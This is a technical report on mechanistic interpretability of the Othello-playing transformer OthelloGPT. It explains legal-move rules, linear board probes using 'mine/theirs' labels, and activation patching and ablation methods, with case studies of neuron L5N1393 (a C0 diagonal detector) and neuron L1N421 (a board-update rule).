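# Finding and testing neurons that implement legal-move rules: sparse probing and ablation in Othello-playing transformers

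## Legal-move rules in Othello and how a neuron could implement one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal activity, what computation the network carries out. Nobody can write down all the rules by which a language model picks its next word, so it is hard to check a claim that some component follows one of them. Board games such as Othello avoid this problem because a few lines of code can list the legal moves in any position. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), only on lists of moves from Othello games. Researchers have since used OthelloGPT to ask whether a single one of its 16,384 neurons can implement a rule such as "this square is legal because of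 that diagonal".

### The rule

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* defines outflanking as placing a disc so that a row of one or more opposing discs has a disc of the mover's colour at each end. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. All discs outflanked in any direction then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank a disc forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Since four squares start full, a game has at most sixty moves.

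Papers differ in how they name the squares. Tournament players use a letter for the column and a number for the row, and most Othello organisations put a1 at the upper left, according to Solitaire Laboratory's *Reversi*. Li and colleagues use the letter for the row and number the columns 1 to 8. Most studies of neurons also use the letter for the row but number the columns 0 to 7. This report uses that last convention from here on, so A0 is the top left corner, H7 is the bottom right, and the centre squares are D3, D4, E3 and E4. The square C0 is C1 in Li and colleagues' numbering and a3 in tournament notation.

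The squares C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal that runs down and to the right from the left edge. If C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc, and E2 holds one of the mover's discs, then the mover may play C0, which flips the disc on D1. In general, a square s is legal when it is empty and, in at least one of the eight directions, the next k squares (k ≥ 1) all hold opposing discs and the square after them holds one of the mover's.

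*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) calls each such configuration a board pattern and counts 1,036 of them, which is the number of directed straight lines of three to eight squares that fit on the board. Of these lines, 76 begin on a centre square, which is never empty, so at most 960 patterns can make a move legal. C0 has sixteen: six along row C, four down column 0 and one up it, four along the diagonal towards H5 and one along the diagonal towards A2. Any one of them makes C0 a legal move, so the rule for C0 is an OR of sixteen ANDs. The three-square diagonal is one of these ANDs.

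### What OthelloGPT learned to predict

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves for training and 3.8 million for validation. Each game is given to the network as a sequence of tokens, one per move, from a vocabulary of the sixty playable squares. The network is trained to predict the next token at every point in the game, without being given the board, the colours or the rules. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, but the work on neurons concerns the random-play version.

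Because the training games are played at random, a perfectly trained OthelloGPT would give all legal moves in a position the same probability. The training loss for a single prediction is −log p(m), where m is the move that came next in the game and p(m) is the probability that the network gave it. If a position has K legal moves and the game generator picks each with probability 1/K, the expected loss is the average of −log p(m) over those K moves. This average reaches its minimum, log K, when the network gives each legal move a probability of exactly 1/K and every other square zero.

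This argument depends on how the generator chooses moves, and the descriptions differ. Li and colleagues write that they sampled the leaves of the game tree uniformly, which, taken literally, would favour moves that lead to more possible games. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested a public corpus of about 990,000 random games and found early moves consistent with a uniform choice at each turn, apart from one opening that a file-size limit had cut short. The network's outputs also fit this description. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had similar log-probabilities, near −2 (about 14%), while illegal moves were near −11 (less than two in a hundred thousand).

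Li and colleagues checked whether the network's top-ranked move was legal and found an error rate of 0.01%, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this result, because they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Checking only the top-ranked move is a lenient test, though, because the network can pass even if it ranks illegal moves just below a legal one. Cao and colleagues had the model play 1,000 games by sampling moves from its whole distribution. It played 885 of them without an illegal move, and its overall error rate was roughly one illegal move in every 500.

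### Residual stream, neurons and logits

At each move of a game, OthelloGPT holds a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, act on it in turn. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on the vector at the current move alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as the equations in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, make plain:

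x(mid) = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x(next) = x(mid) + MLP(x(mid))

The MLP in each layer consists of 2,048 neurons. A neuron has input weights r, a vector of 512 numbers; a bias b, which is a single number; and output weights v, another 512 numbers. It computes

a = GELU(r · x + b), and adds a v to the residual stream.

Here a is the neuron's activation. The dot product r · x measures how far the residual stream points in the direction r. GELU is a smooth switch: it multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so it returns almost nothing when z is well below zero and almost exactly z when z is well above. (The network also rescales the vector before each block uses it; x in the formula stands for the rescaled version.)

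After layer 7, the network computes a logit for each move m as the dot product u(m) · x, where u(m) is that move's own vector. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Because x is the sum of everything that earlier components added, the logit is also a sum, and one neuron directly contributes a (v · u(m)) to it, up to the final rescaling. Measuring this contribution is called direct attribution, and it leaves out whatever later layers do with the neuron's output.

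These parts are enough to build a rule neuron by hand. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for "C0 is empty", another for "D1 is theirs" and another for "E2 is mine". The vector r can be chosen so that each condition adds 4 to the dot product when true and 0 when false, with b set to −10. When all three conditions hold, the input to the switch is 2 and the activation is about 1.95. When two hold, the input is −2 and the activation is about −0.05, and with fewer it is practically zero, so the neuron computes an AND. If v points along u(C0), the neuron raises the logit of C0 when all three conditions hold. Several such neurons can implement the OR by raising the same logit, or a single neuron can have weights that let more than one pattern clear its threshold.

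When two patterns make C0 legal at once, this design scores C0 above the other legal moves, because two neurons raise its score. Training on this data favors an even spread across legal moves, so some other part of the network would have to level the scores. Even if a neuron that implements a legal-move rule can be built by hand, training may not produce one.

### From moves to a board, and from the board to moves

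The hand-built neuron works only if the residual stream already encodes the state of each square. The model has to compute that state, because its input lists only moves and a disc can change colour many times after it is placed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account as a two-step procedure in which OthelloGPT's early layers compute the board state and its later layers use it to determine the legal moves.

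Working out the board is harder for a transformer than for a person or an ordinary program, which would update the board after every move. OthelloGPT doesn't finish computing the board for move 20 until some middle layer, so the early layers at move 21 can't use it. The network has to reconstruct each board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Evidence that it does so comes from board-state probes. A board-state probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the finished network's residual stream to read the state of each square. It has three weight vectors per square, for empty, mine and theirs, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The probe takes the dot product of each vector with x and picks the state with the largest result. The 64 squares give 192 directions in total, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) explain in *Tensor Product Representation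 Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

Linear probes read the board more accurately when squares are labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the error rate never fell below 20%. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe and changed the labels. Their probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest point they measured to 99.6% near the top of the network. Always guessing the most common state of each square scores 61.8%.

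Why did the old labels fail? Black's discs are "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" a move later. A direction that stands for "mine" therefore marks the black discs at one move and the white discs at the next, and a classifier that must tie a fixed direction to black finds the signal cancelling itself out. (Odd and even moves are only a shorthand for whose turn it is. After a forfeited turn the same colour moves twice, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to settle the labels.)

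Both findings matter for neurons. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out that the rule for a legal move refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's, not to black or white. A neuron that detects "D1 is theirs" can therefore use the same input weights for both players. If the model represented discs by absolute colour, the neuron would also need input about whose turn it was. A neuron's only access to the residual stream is the dot product r · x, so it can test a condition in one step only if the condition has a direction. The hand-built neuron would therefore not work if the residual stream encoded the board only nonlinearly.

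An accurate probe might still detect information that the network never uses. To test this, Nanda and colleagues edited the residual stream. To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for the new state at every layer, then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.10 errors (illegal squares included plus legal squares missed), compared with 2.72 without the edit. For erasing a disc, the averages were 0.02 and 2.73. The model's moves therefore depend on these directions, but it is a separate question whether one can safely interpret an individual neuron's weights by comparing them with these directions.

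The two-step account is a first approximation. Lin and colleagues report that the board is mostly settled around layer 5 and the legal moves in the last two layers, but the boundary isn't sharp, since even very early layers carry some information about which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct set of legal moves sometimes emerges in an earlier layer than a fully correct board does, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. They suggest that simpler clues are enough late in the game, when an empty square is increasingly likely to be legal anyway. Yet in 1,000 endgame positions, editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. The model seems to keep using the board to predict moves while also using some other method. If so, a neuron that detects a board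 pattern may be only one of several reasons why the model predicts the move.

### Scoring a match and removing a neuron

To test whether a neuron's activity fits a rule, researchers treat the neuron as a classifier for the board pattern the rule describes. They count the neuron as firing when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, then compare its firing with the true board over many positions. Precision (P) is the share of firings at which the pattern is present. Recall (R) is the share of positions with the pattern at which the neuron fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

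Suppose the C0 diagonal occurs in 1,000 out of 60,000 positions, and a neuron fires 1,200 times, 950 of them at positions with the diagonal. Its precision is 0.79, its recall 0.95 and its F1 score 0.86. Accuracy would be misleading, because a neuron that never fired would have 98% accuracy.

A neuron can have a perfect F1 score without carrying any information about where a pattern is on the board. Lin and colleagues found neurons with a non-zero activation at every move of every game. Such a neuron perfectly classifies whether at least one board pattern is present, because a player who can move always has a pattern somewhere. Lin and colleagues excluded these neurons by requiring that all of a neuron's patterns make the same square legal.

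Scores of this kind are correlations. Finding out what a neuron contributes requires intervening on it, usually by ablation. The researcher runs the network on a position and replaces the neuron's activation a with another value a′, which changes the residual stream by (a′ − a) v. The researcher then runs the later layers and records how the logits or probabilities change. Unlike direct attribution, ablation includes effects that pass through later layers.

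In zero ablation, a′ is 0. In mean ablation, it is the neuron's average activation over many positions. In resample ablation, it is the neuron's activation on another input, ideally one that differs in the feature being studied, such as a game in which D1 is not theirs. Zero and the mean are close for a neuron that is nearly inactive except when its pattern appears, but they can be far apart for a neuron that is always active, and the choice between them can then change the result.

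The choice of measure matters as much as the replacement value. Suppose a position has eight legal moves at 12.5% each, and an ablation lowers the logit of one of them by 1. That move's probability falls to about 5%, but illegal moves are so much less probable that it is still among the top eight, and legal-move accuracy does not change. Singh and colleagues switched to probability-based measures for this reason.

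### Four claims in one sentence

"This neuron implements the rule" can mean at least four things, and different experiments bear on each.

The weakest claim is that the neuron's activity matches the rule, meaning that it fires when the pattern is present and only then. Precision, recall and F1 measure this directly. These scores depend on which positions are sampled, and random games contain some patterns far more often than others.

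If the neuron is necessary, ablating it at positions where the diagonal makes C0 legal should lower the probability the model assigns to C0. Necessity comes in degrees, so the size of the drop also matters.

Ablating the neuron should do harm only in the positions that the rule covers. It is easy to check that other squares keep their probability. A stricter control is to check that C0 loses much less probability when a pattern along row C makes it legal and the diagonal pattern is absent. Without this control, a neuron that raises C0's probability in many kinds of positions would be mistaken for a diagonal detector.

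A sufficiency test instead keeps only the proposed explanation and measures what the model can still do. One version keeps the proposed neurons and ablates the others, which tests whether those neurons are enough. Another overwrites a neuron's activation with the value that the rule predicts, which tests whether the rule captures everything about the neuron that the rest of the network uses. The second version can succeed where the first fails, for instance when a rule describes each neuron well but the model needs hundreds of them.

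A neuron can fire exactly when a rule holds and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 fires at exactly those positions where C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, giving it an F1 score of 1. Suppose also that its output weights are perpendicular to u(C0) and to every direction that later layers read, while another neuron in the same layer promotes C0. Setting the first neuron's activation to zero leaves the probability of C0 unchanged, so the neuron is not necessary. Since the ablation changes nothing else either, the neuron has no specific effect. If we keep this neuron and silence the rest of the layer, the layer no longer promotes C0, so the neuron is not sufficient either.

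An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence against a neuron than a large, well-controlled drop is in its favour, because other parts of the network may compensate. If the position also contains a row pattern that makes C0 legal, other neurons may keep the move's probability high, so the experimenter needs positions where only the diagonal makes the move legal. Later layers may also offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair. This is likely in OthelloGPT because Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Nanda saw suggestive signs of self-repair: the last MLP layer was lowering a particular logit, and when he disturbed the network elsewhere, it lowered that logit less, which offset part of the damage.

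## Neuron 1393 in layer 5, found by attribution and read from its weights

L5N1393 is probably the trained network's counterpart to the hand-built neuron for "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine". Nanda found it in early 2023 while trying to work out which parts of OthelloGPT reacted when he changed a single move in one game. Studying the neuron also gave him the idea that the network labels discs "mine" and "theirs", so its discovery predates the probes that researchers now use to read it.

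### Copying activations between two games

Nanda used activation patching, which runs a network on two nearly identical inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. His clean input was the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game. For the corrupted input, he changed only the last move, from H0 to G0, which turned C0 from legal to illegal. This is probably because a disc on G0 can flip E2, which is on the same diagonal, while no line from H0 passes through D1 or E2.

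The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean game, store every activation and record the logit of C0, L(clean).
2. Run it on the corrupted game and record L(corrupted).
3. Run the corrupted game again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual and record L(patched).
4. Compute the share of the difference that the patch restores: R = (L(patched) − L(corrupted)) / (L(clean) − L(corrupted)).

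R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the logit completely. Since the two games share their first 29 moves, most of the network's activity is the same in both runs, and copying that activity from one run to the other has no effect. A large R therefore suggests that the patched component carries information about the changed move's effects.

Nanda first patched the outputs of whole layers. The MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, the attention heads in layer 7 and the MLP in layer 4 mattered a little, and the rest had no effect. He then turned to single neurons. Patching all 16,384 would have taken too long, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the two games. (This shortcut could miss a neuron whose activation changes little but whose output weights are large.)

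Patching from the corrupted game into the clean one is the resample ablation described earlier. Using it, Nanda found that none of the neurons he tried was necessary, although a few in layer 7 mattered a bit. When he patched clean values into the corrupted game, several neurons had large effects, and L5N1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit.

Redundancy could explain how a neuron restores most of a logit that hardly depends on it. Suppose two neurons can each raise C0's logit, and either one is enough for the later layers. Both are active in the clean game, so removing one changes little, but switching one on in the corrupted game, where neither is active, restores the logit. Nanda offers much the same explanation, pointing to dropout and to how small a part of the network one neuron is.

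The 75% is also hard to interpret because the patch creates a combination the network never produces by itself. L5N1393 is active as if the diagonal were there, while the rest of the residual stream still encodes a board on which C0 is illegal. After the patch, neurons in layer 7 that had strongly lowered C0's logit were much less active, which Nanda saw as a sign of the self-repair mentioned earlier. Part of the recovery may therefore come from later layers reacting to an unusual input.

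### The direct part of the effect

Part of the 75% comes straight from the neuron's output weights, and direct attribution measures that part. The formula given earlier, a (v · u(m)), left out the final rescaling, in which the network centres the residual stream and divides it by its standard deviation, s, a step called layer normalisation. With that step included, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of move m is

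a (v · u(m)) / s,

where u(m) is the move's unembedding vector, with the constants of the normalisation step folded in. The formula treats s as fixed, although removing the neuron would change it slightly.

As an example with invented numbers, let a = 3, v · u(C0) = 2, v · u(D1) = 0.4 and s = 4. The neuron directly adds 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5 to the logit of C0 and 0.3 to that of D1. If the neuron is inactive in the corrupted game and C0's logit is 8 lower there, patching in the clean activation directly restores 1.5 of the 8, or 19%. If the measured recovery is 75%, the logit has risen by 6, and the other 4.5 must come through layers 6 and 7.

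The real neuron behaves this way, at least qualitatively. Nanda reports that the 75% was significantly more than the neuron's direct attribution, and he saw the patch change the activations of some neurons in layer 6. Ranking neurons by direct attribution alone would have underrated L5N1393.

Direct attribution takes little compute, since a single run gives a value for every neuron. When Nanda compared these values between the two games, about ten neurons stood out. Two of them were in layer 7, and their contributions to the C0 logit changed by +2.43 and −2.47. Each looks important in a ranking, but together they changed the logit by only −0.04.

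### A neuron that fires on alternate moves

To find out what L5N1393 responds to, Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and examined the 30 moves at which the neuron was most active. Within a game, it tended to fire on every other move, on Black's turns in some games and White's in others.

If D1 stays white, E2 stays black and C0 stays empty for six moves, L5N1393 would fire only at the three where Black is to move, because only Black can then capture along the diagonal by playing C0. A neuron that detected "D1 is white and E2 is black" would fire at all six. If the colours on the two squares were reversed, L5N1393 would fire on White's turns instead.

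Nanda then averaged the boards at these 30 moves, reversing the colours on every second move so that the values represented the player to move and the opponent. D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player to move. He saw similar behaviour in a few other neurons and guessed that linear probes had failed on OthelloGPT because their labels were wrong.

He tested the guess before checking the neuron any further. He trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped the two colours in its output, and the two probes' colour directions were almost the negatives of each other. A single probe with the labels "mine" and "theirs" therefore suffices. (Nanda had been thinking of "next" and "previous" player, and credits the interpretability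 researcher Chris Olah with the simpler wording.)

The attention heads provide separate evidence for these labels. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda had seen such heads at the start of his project without recognising what they meant.

### Reading the weights through the probe

With a probe, one can interpret a neuron's weights without running any games. The probe has three vectors for each square, but its answer depends only on the differences between them, so two directions are enough. Nanda used

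colour = mine − theirs, and empty = blank − ½ mine − ½ theirs.

He then took the cosine similarity between L5N1393's input weights r and each direction. A positive cosine with a square's colour direction means the neuron's input rises when the disc is mine, and a negative one means it rises when the disc is theirs. For L5N1393, the squares C0 (empty), D1 (theirs) and E2 (mine) stood out. Singh and colleagues later applied the same idea to many neurons, keeping each direction whose cosine lay more than two standard deviations from the mean.

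This agrees with the top examples. The two methods are partly independent, because the averages came from the true boards and used no probe, and Nanda had picked the neuron before he had a probe. But the cosines don't show that the neuron computes an AND. In the hand-built neuron, each condition added 4 to the input and the bias was −10, so all three had to hold. With the same input weights and a bias of −2, any one condition would switch the neuron on. The cosines would be the same in both cases, so only the bias or the activations can show which rule the neuron follows.

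The probe directions also explain only part of the neuron's input. Nanda reports that the space they span accounts for 64% of it. That space has about 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 24% if the figure is a share of squared length. L5N1393 clearly reads the board more than chance would predict. But the 64% covers all the squares, and the remaining 36% could include other information that affects when the neuron fires.

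If the neuron promotes C0, its output weights v should have a large positive product with u(C0) and small products with the vectors of other moves. Nanda found a strong boost to C0 and a slight one to D1. The boost to D1 is odd because D1 is already occupied whenever the proposed pattern is present, and Nanda took it as a sign that this interpretation of the neuron might be wrong. The boost would do little harm, since illegal moves score so far below legal ones, but it suggests either that v overlaps with a neighbouring square's vector for no useful reason or that the neuron has some further role.

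Nanda's probe also misled him about a group of neurons in layer 4. Each neuron's output weights seemed to write "this square is empty" for a different square. This was surprising because a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there, which attention can compute almost immediately, so there seemed to be no need for neurons in layer 4 to compute it again. Nanda and colleagues later found that their probe distinguished empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy on the initial token embedding and 98.9% after the first layer's attention heads.

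These neurons were probably promoting moves, since their output weights matched the unembedding vectors even better, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. Nanda had trained his probe after layer 6, where a high logit for a square is a good sign that the square is empty, and the probe's "empty" directions had apparently picked up part of the unembedding directions. L5N1393's input weights, which align with "C0 is empty", may therefore partly detect that earlier layers have already begun to raise the logit for C0.

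### Top examples and the full range of activations

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking for what its strongest activations have in common. Apart Research's *OthelloScope*, a hackathon project, set out to provide a page of such examples for every MLP neuron in OthelloGPT, modelled on Neuroscope, a tool for language models. According to fxnnxc's *Understand the interpretation of Othello*, each page also shows how the neuron affects the logits of the sixty moves, so a reader can compare the boards that activate a neuron with the moves it promotes. Top examples are poorly suited to distinguishing neurons with one meaning from neurons with several, which Apart Research listed among the project's main challenges.

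*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the examples that most activate a neuron can be badly misleading. It looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples opened with a date, as in accounts of historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about characters handling documents, cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have described the neuron clearly but wrongly.

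Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over four datasets, so this neuron was typical. They also showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether these were top examples or random picks. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

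Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near one another, and so to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so the furthest sentences in a new dataset resemble each other in a different way. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

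L5N1393 has passed a weaker test than that. Its 30 top examples came from 50 random games, and since a diagonal can persist for many moves, several examples may come from the same game. Championship games, where players don't choose moves at random, would provide a second dataset. The interpretation is more credible because it is far more exact than "songs" or "dates", it involves squares that the rules connect to C0, and the neuron's output promotes C0. A random direction would be unlikely to meet all these conditions.

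Othello also allows a better check, because a program can decide for every position whether it contains the diagonal. Nanda plotted the neuron's activations as two histograms, one for positions with the diagonal and one for those without. If the neuron detected exactly this pattern, the two would hardly overlap. Almost all the positions with high activations contained the diagonal. But the activation was negative in many other positions with the diagonal, which for a GELU neuron means that the neuron was practically off.

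The neuron has high precision at a high threshold but incomplete recall. Nanda called the pattern "necessary not sufficient", meaning that a strong activation requires the pattern but the pattern doesn't guarantee a strong activation. This doesn't show whether the network needs the neuron. He suspected that the real rule included an extra condition he had missed, and suggested comparing the most positive and most negative cases among the positions with the diagonal. Describing only the top 1% of activations could not have revealed that the pattern also occurs without a strong activation.

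### How far to trust the probe

Reading weights through a probe assumes that the probe's directions represent the current colours of the discs. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a disc's colour can often be predicted from who placed it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurate such predictions can be. He trained predictors whose inputs were, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player and how long ago, along with a few facts such as the move number. The predictors had no access to the network's activations and never computed a flip.

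| Labels | Predictor without flips | Linear probe | Share of the gap to 100% that the probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| black / white / empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| mine / theirs / empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The mine/theirs probe passes easily, closing 92% of the gap between the predictor without flips and a perfect score. It could not do this without information about flips. The supposed rule for L5N1393 requires that information because it depends on the current colours of D1 and E2. On occupied squares alone, the predictor without flips was right only 65% of the time, so a neuron that relied on who had placed each disc would often get the diagonal wrong.

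The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. Its score of 74% is above Garg's chance level of 46%, but it is no evidence that the network tracks captures. A probe with a hidden layer reached 89% on the same labels and closed 45% of the gap. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than earlier studies used, so their scores may be too low. However, a baseline that approximated flips by a rule of thumb would be harder to beat and would shrink the advantage of all the probes.

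Garg's comparison covers what can be read from the activations, and he notes that it does not test whether the network uses that information. A probe can also be accurate without having found the network's own direction. Nanda points out that a probe could work well even if its direction had a cosine of only 0.7 with the true one. Correlations between the states of different squares add to the problem. For example, a corner can be filled only after one of its neighbours, so the probe direction for the corner may include part of the neighbours' directions. A neuron that reads a neighbour would then seem to read the corner.

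The network might also hold a second copy of the board that the probe misses but a neuron uses. Singh and colleagues tested for this at the end of layer 5. They trained a probe for each square on 50,000 games, and the probes scored 99.4% on 10,000 others. For each square, they then removed the two residual-stream directions that the probe's answer depends on and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes scored 33%. They conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

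If so, a neuron in this part of the network that responds to D1's colour has to get it from the directions that the probe identifies, which supports reading weights in this way. The 33% figure is strange, though, because random guessing scores 33% only when the three classes are equally common. Squares are empty nearly half the time, so a probe that had learned nothing could reach about 46% by always answering "empty". The new probe should do better still, since the residual stream still contained the states of neighbouring squares, which are informative. The figure would make sense if the test gave the three states equal weight or if the retraining failed. The experiment also tested only for a second linear copy, at one point in the network.

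### Which of the four claims L5N1393 meets

When L5N1393 is strongly active, the diagonal pattern (C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine) is almost always present, and the neuron's input weights match this pattern. But the neuron also stays off in many positions with the pattern, so it is too broad to say that it fires whenever the pattern is present. Nanda doesn't give the counts needed to compute an F1 score.

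There is no evidence so far that the neuron is necessary. In the only relevant test, the resample ablation, no single neuron proved necessary. That test covered one position in a network with a good deal of redundancy, so it doesn't rule out that C0 depends on the neuron at other positions.

The experiment shows that, in one position, the neuron can cause a large rise in C0's logit, which a probe or a set of top examples could not show. The 75% recovery does not prove sufficiency, because Nanda ran neither of the sufficiency tests described earlier. He left the rest of the network running on a game that shared 29 of its 30 moves with the original, and he inserted the neuron's actual activation, including any part of it that the rule does not describe.

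The neuron's specificity is untested. Its output weights mainly favour C0, but they can't show whether it also supports C0 when a row or column makes that move legal. Only ablation can show that, and Nanda left it as a next step for once he had a rule that separated the two histograms more cleanly.

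## Neuron 421 in layer 1, whose rule is not quite the rule of the game

L1N421 helps compute the board state that L5N1393 uses as input. When L1N421 fires, it pushes the model's representation of three squares, B4, C4 and D4, towards "theirs". Its rule therefore concerns how the board changes after a move, not which moves are legal. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project behind *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, presents the case study of this neuron. It traces one change in the residual stream backwards, component by component, towards the move that caused it.

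Once a player has taken A4, the turn passes, so that player's discs, including any just captured down column 4, now count as "theirs".

### A square that changes between two layers

The author looked for a square whose probe reading changes from one layer to the next, since this narrows the search to a few components. The earliest case that comes close in the first test game, game 0, is at move index 5 (the sixth move), when a player takes A4. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs".

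Because the residual stream is a sum, this reading splits into parts. The author took the dot product of each part with the probe's "C4 is mine" direction:

- the residual stream entering layer 1: −0.0653
- the attention heads of layer 1: +0.1932
- the MLP of layer 1: −0.7668

Only the ratios matter, because the length of the probe direction is arbitrary. The first number is close to zero, which fits the undecided reading. The attention heads moved the value slightly in the wrong direction, so the MLP must have caused the change.

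The MLP's contribution splits further into 2,048 parts, one per neuron, by the same direct attribution that Nanda applied to logits, with the probe direction in place of a move's vector. L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change, and the next two neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together supply another 30%. Like L1N421, those two fire rarely and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs". L1N421's output weights point away from "mine" at B4, C4 and D4, so it always moves the three squares together.

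The probe is a weak point in this first step. Nanda trained it after layer 6 and found that it worked less well at layer 3 than at layer 4, but the case study applies it after layers 0 and 1. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* notes that a separate probe for each layer might give somewhat different results. Some of the uncertainty about C4 after layer 0 could therefore come from the probe fitting that layer poorly.

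### Back to the move A4

To find what activated L1N421, the author projected the output of each earlier component onto the neuron's input weights, which requires no probe. The table gives the results for games 0 and 11. In game 11, a player takes A4 while B4 is still empty, and L1N421 does not activate.

| Contribution to L1N421's input | Game 0 (B4 filled) | Game 11 (B4 empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the latest move | 0.998 | 1.16 |
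| Layer 0 attention heads | 1.504 | 0.20 |
| Layer 0 MLP | 1.121 | −0.58 |
| Layer 1 attention heads | −0.081 | −0.305 |
| Total, before the bias | 3.54 | 0.48 |

In game 0, neuron L0N260 dominates the contribution of the layer 0 MLP. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a companion note by the same author, describes the family it belongs to. For each of the sixty playable squares, layer 0 seems to have exactly one neuron that fires when a player takes that square and at no other move; L0N260 is the neuron for A4. The author selected these neurons in game 0, requiring each to write "this square is not empty" more than 100 times as strongly as the layer's average neuron, and then checked by hand that they behaved the same way in other games. They take their input almost entirely from the embedding, which already identifies the latest move, and the author suggests that the network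 may repeat this information because it has spare capacity.

This trace suggested a first version of the rule: if the last move was A4, push the squares below it towards "theirs". According to the case study, this version accounts for 20 to 25% of the change in C4's reading. L1N421 supplies 37% of the change, and the two A4 signals (the embedding and the layer 0 MLP) supply 0.998 + 1.121 of the neuron's total input of 3.54, or 60%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 22%.

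A neuron is closer to a switch, whereas the multiplication assumes that its output is proportional to its input. Without the A4 signals, L1N421's input would fall to 1.42 before adding the bias, whose value the case study doesn't give. If 1.42 is too little to switch the neuron on, all 37% depends on A4. The other 40% of the input came from the layer 0 attention heads, in roughly equal amounts, and the author did not try to interpret this part. Those heads contributed far less in game 11, so they may well carry the information that the squares below A4 are filled. The finished rule includes that condition, so it could then account for more than 22% of the change.

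### Thirteen games that did not fit

The first version of the rule is wrong about Othello, because a player who takes A4 may capture only along row A or a diagonal, which leaves the rest of column 4 unchanged. The author checked 50 test games that include the move A4. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after the move. One of the two squares was empty in six of these games, and at least one held a "mine" disc in the other seven.

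L1N421 might have fired in all 13 games, leaving later layers to repair the damage, or the network might have had some way to keep it quiet. In fact the neuron stayed silent in all six games with an empty square and fired, wrongly, in all seven with a "mine" disc. The author refined the rule accordingly:

the last move was A4 AND B4 is filled AND C4 is filled → push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

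D4 needs no condition of its own, because it is a centre square and therefore never empty.

Whenever A4 captures down the column, this rule is right about B4 and C4. The move flips B4, and C4 either flips too or is the disc that closes the line, so both end up "theirs". The rule can fail when A4 captures only in other directions. In five of the seven failures, C4 was "mine" but B4 was not. B4 must then have already belonged to the player who took A4, and a player cannot capture down a column that begins with their own disc. L1N421 fires anyway because its rule ignores disc colour.

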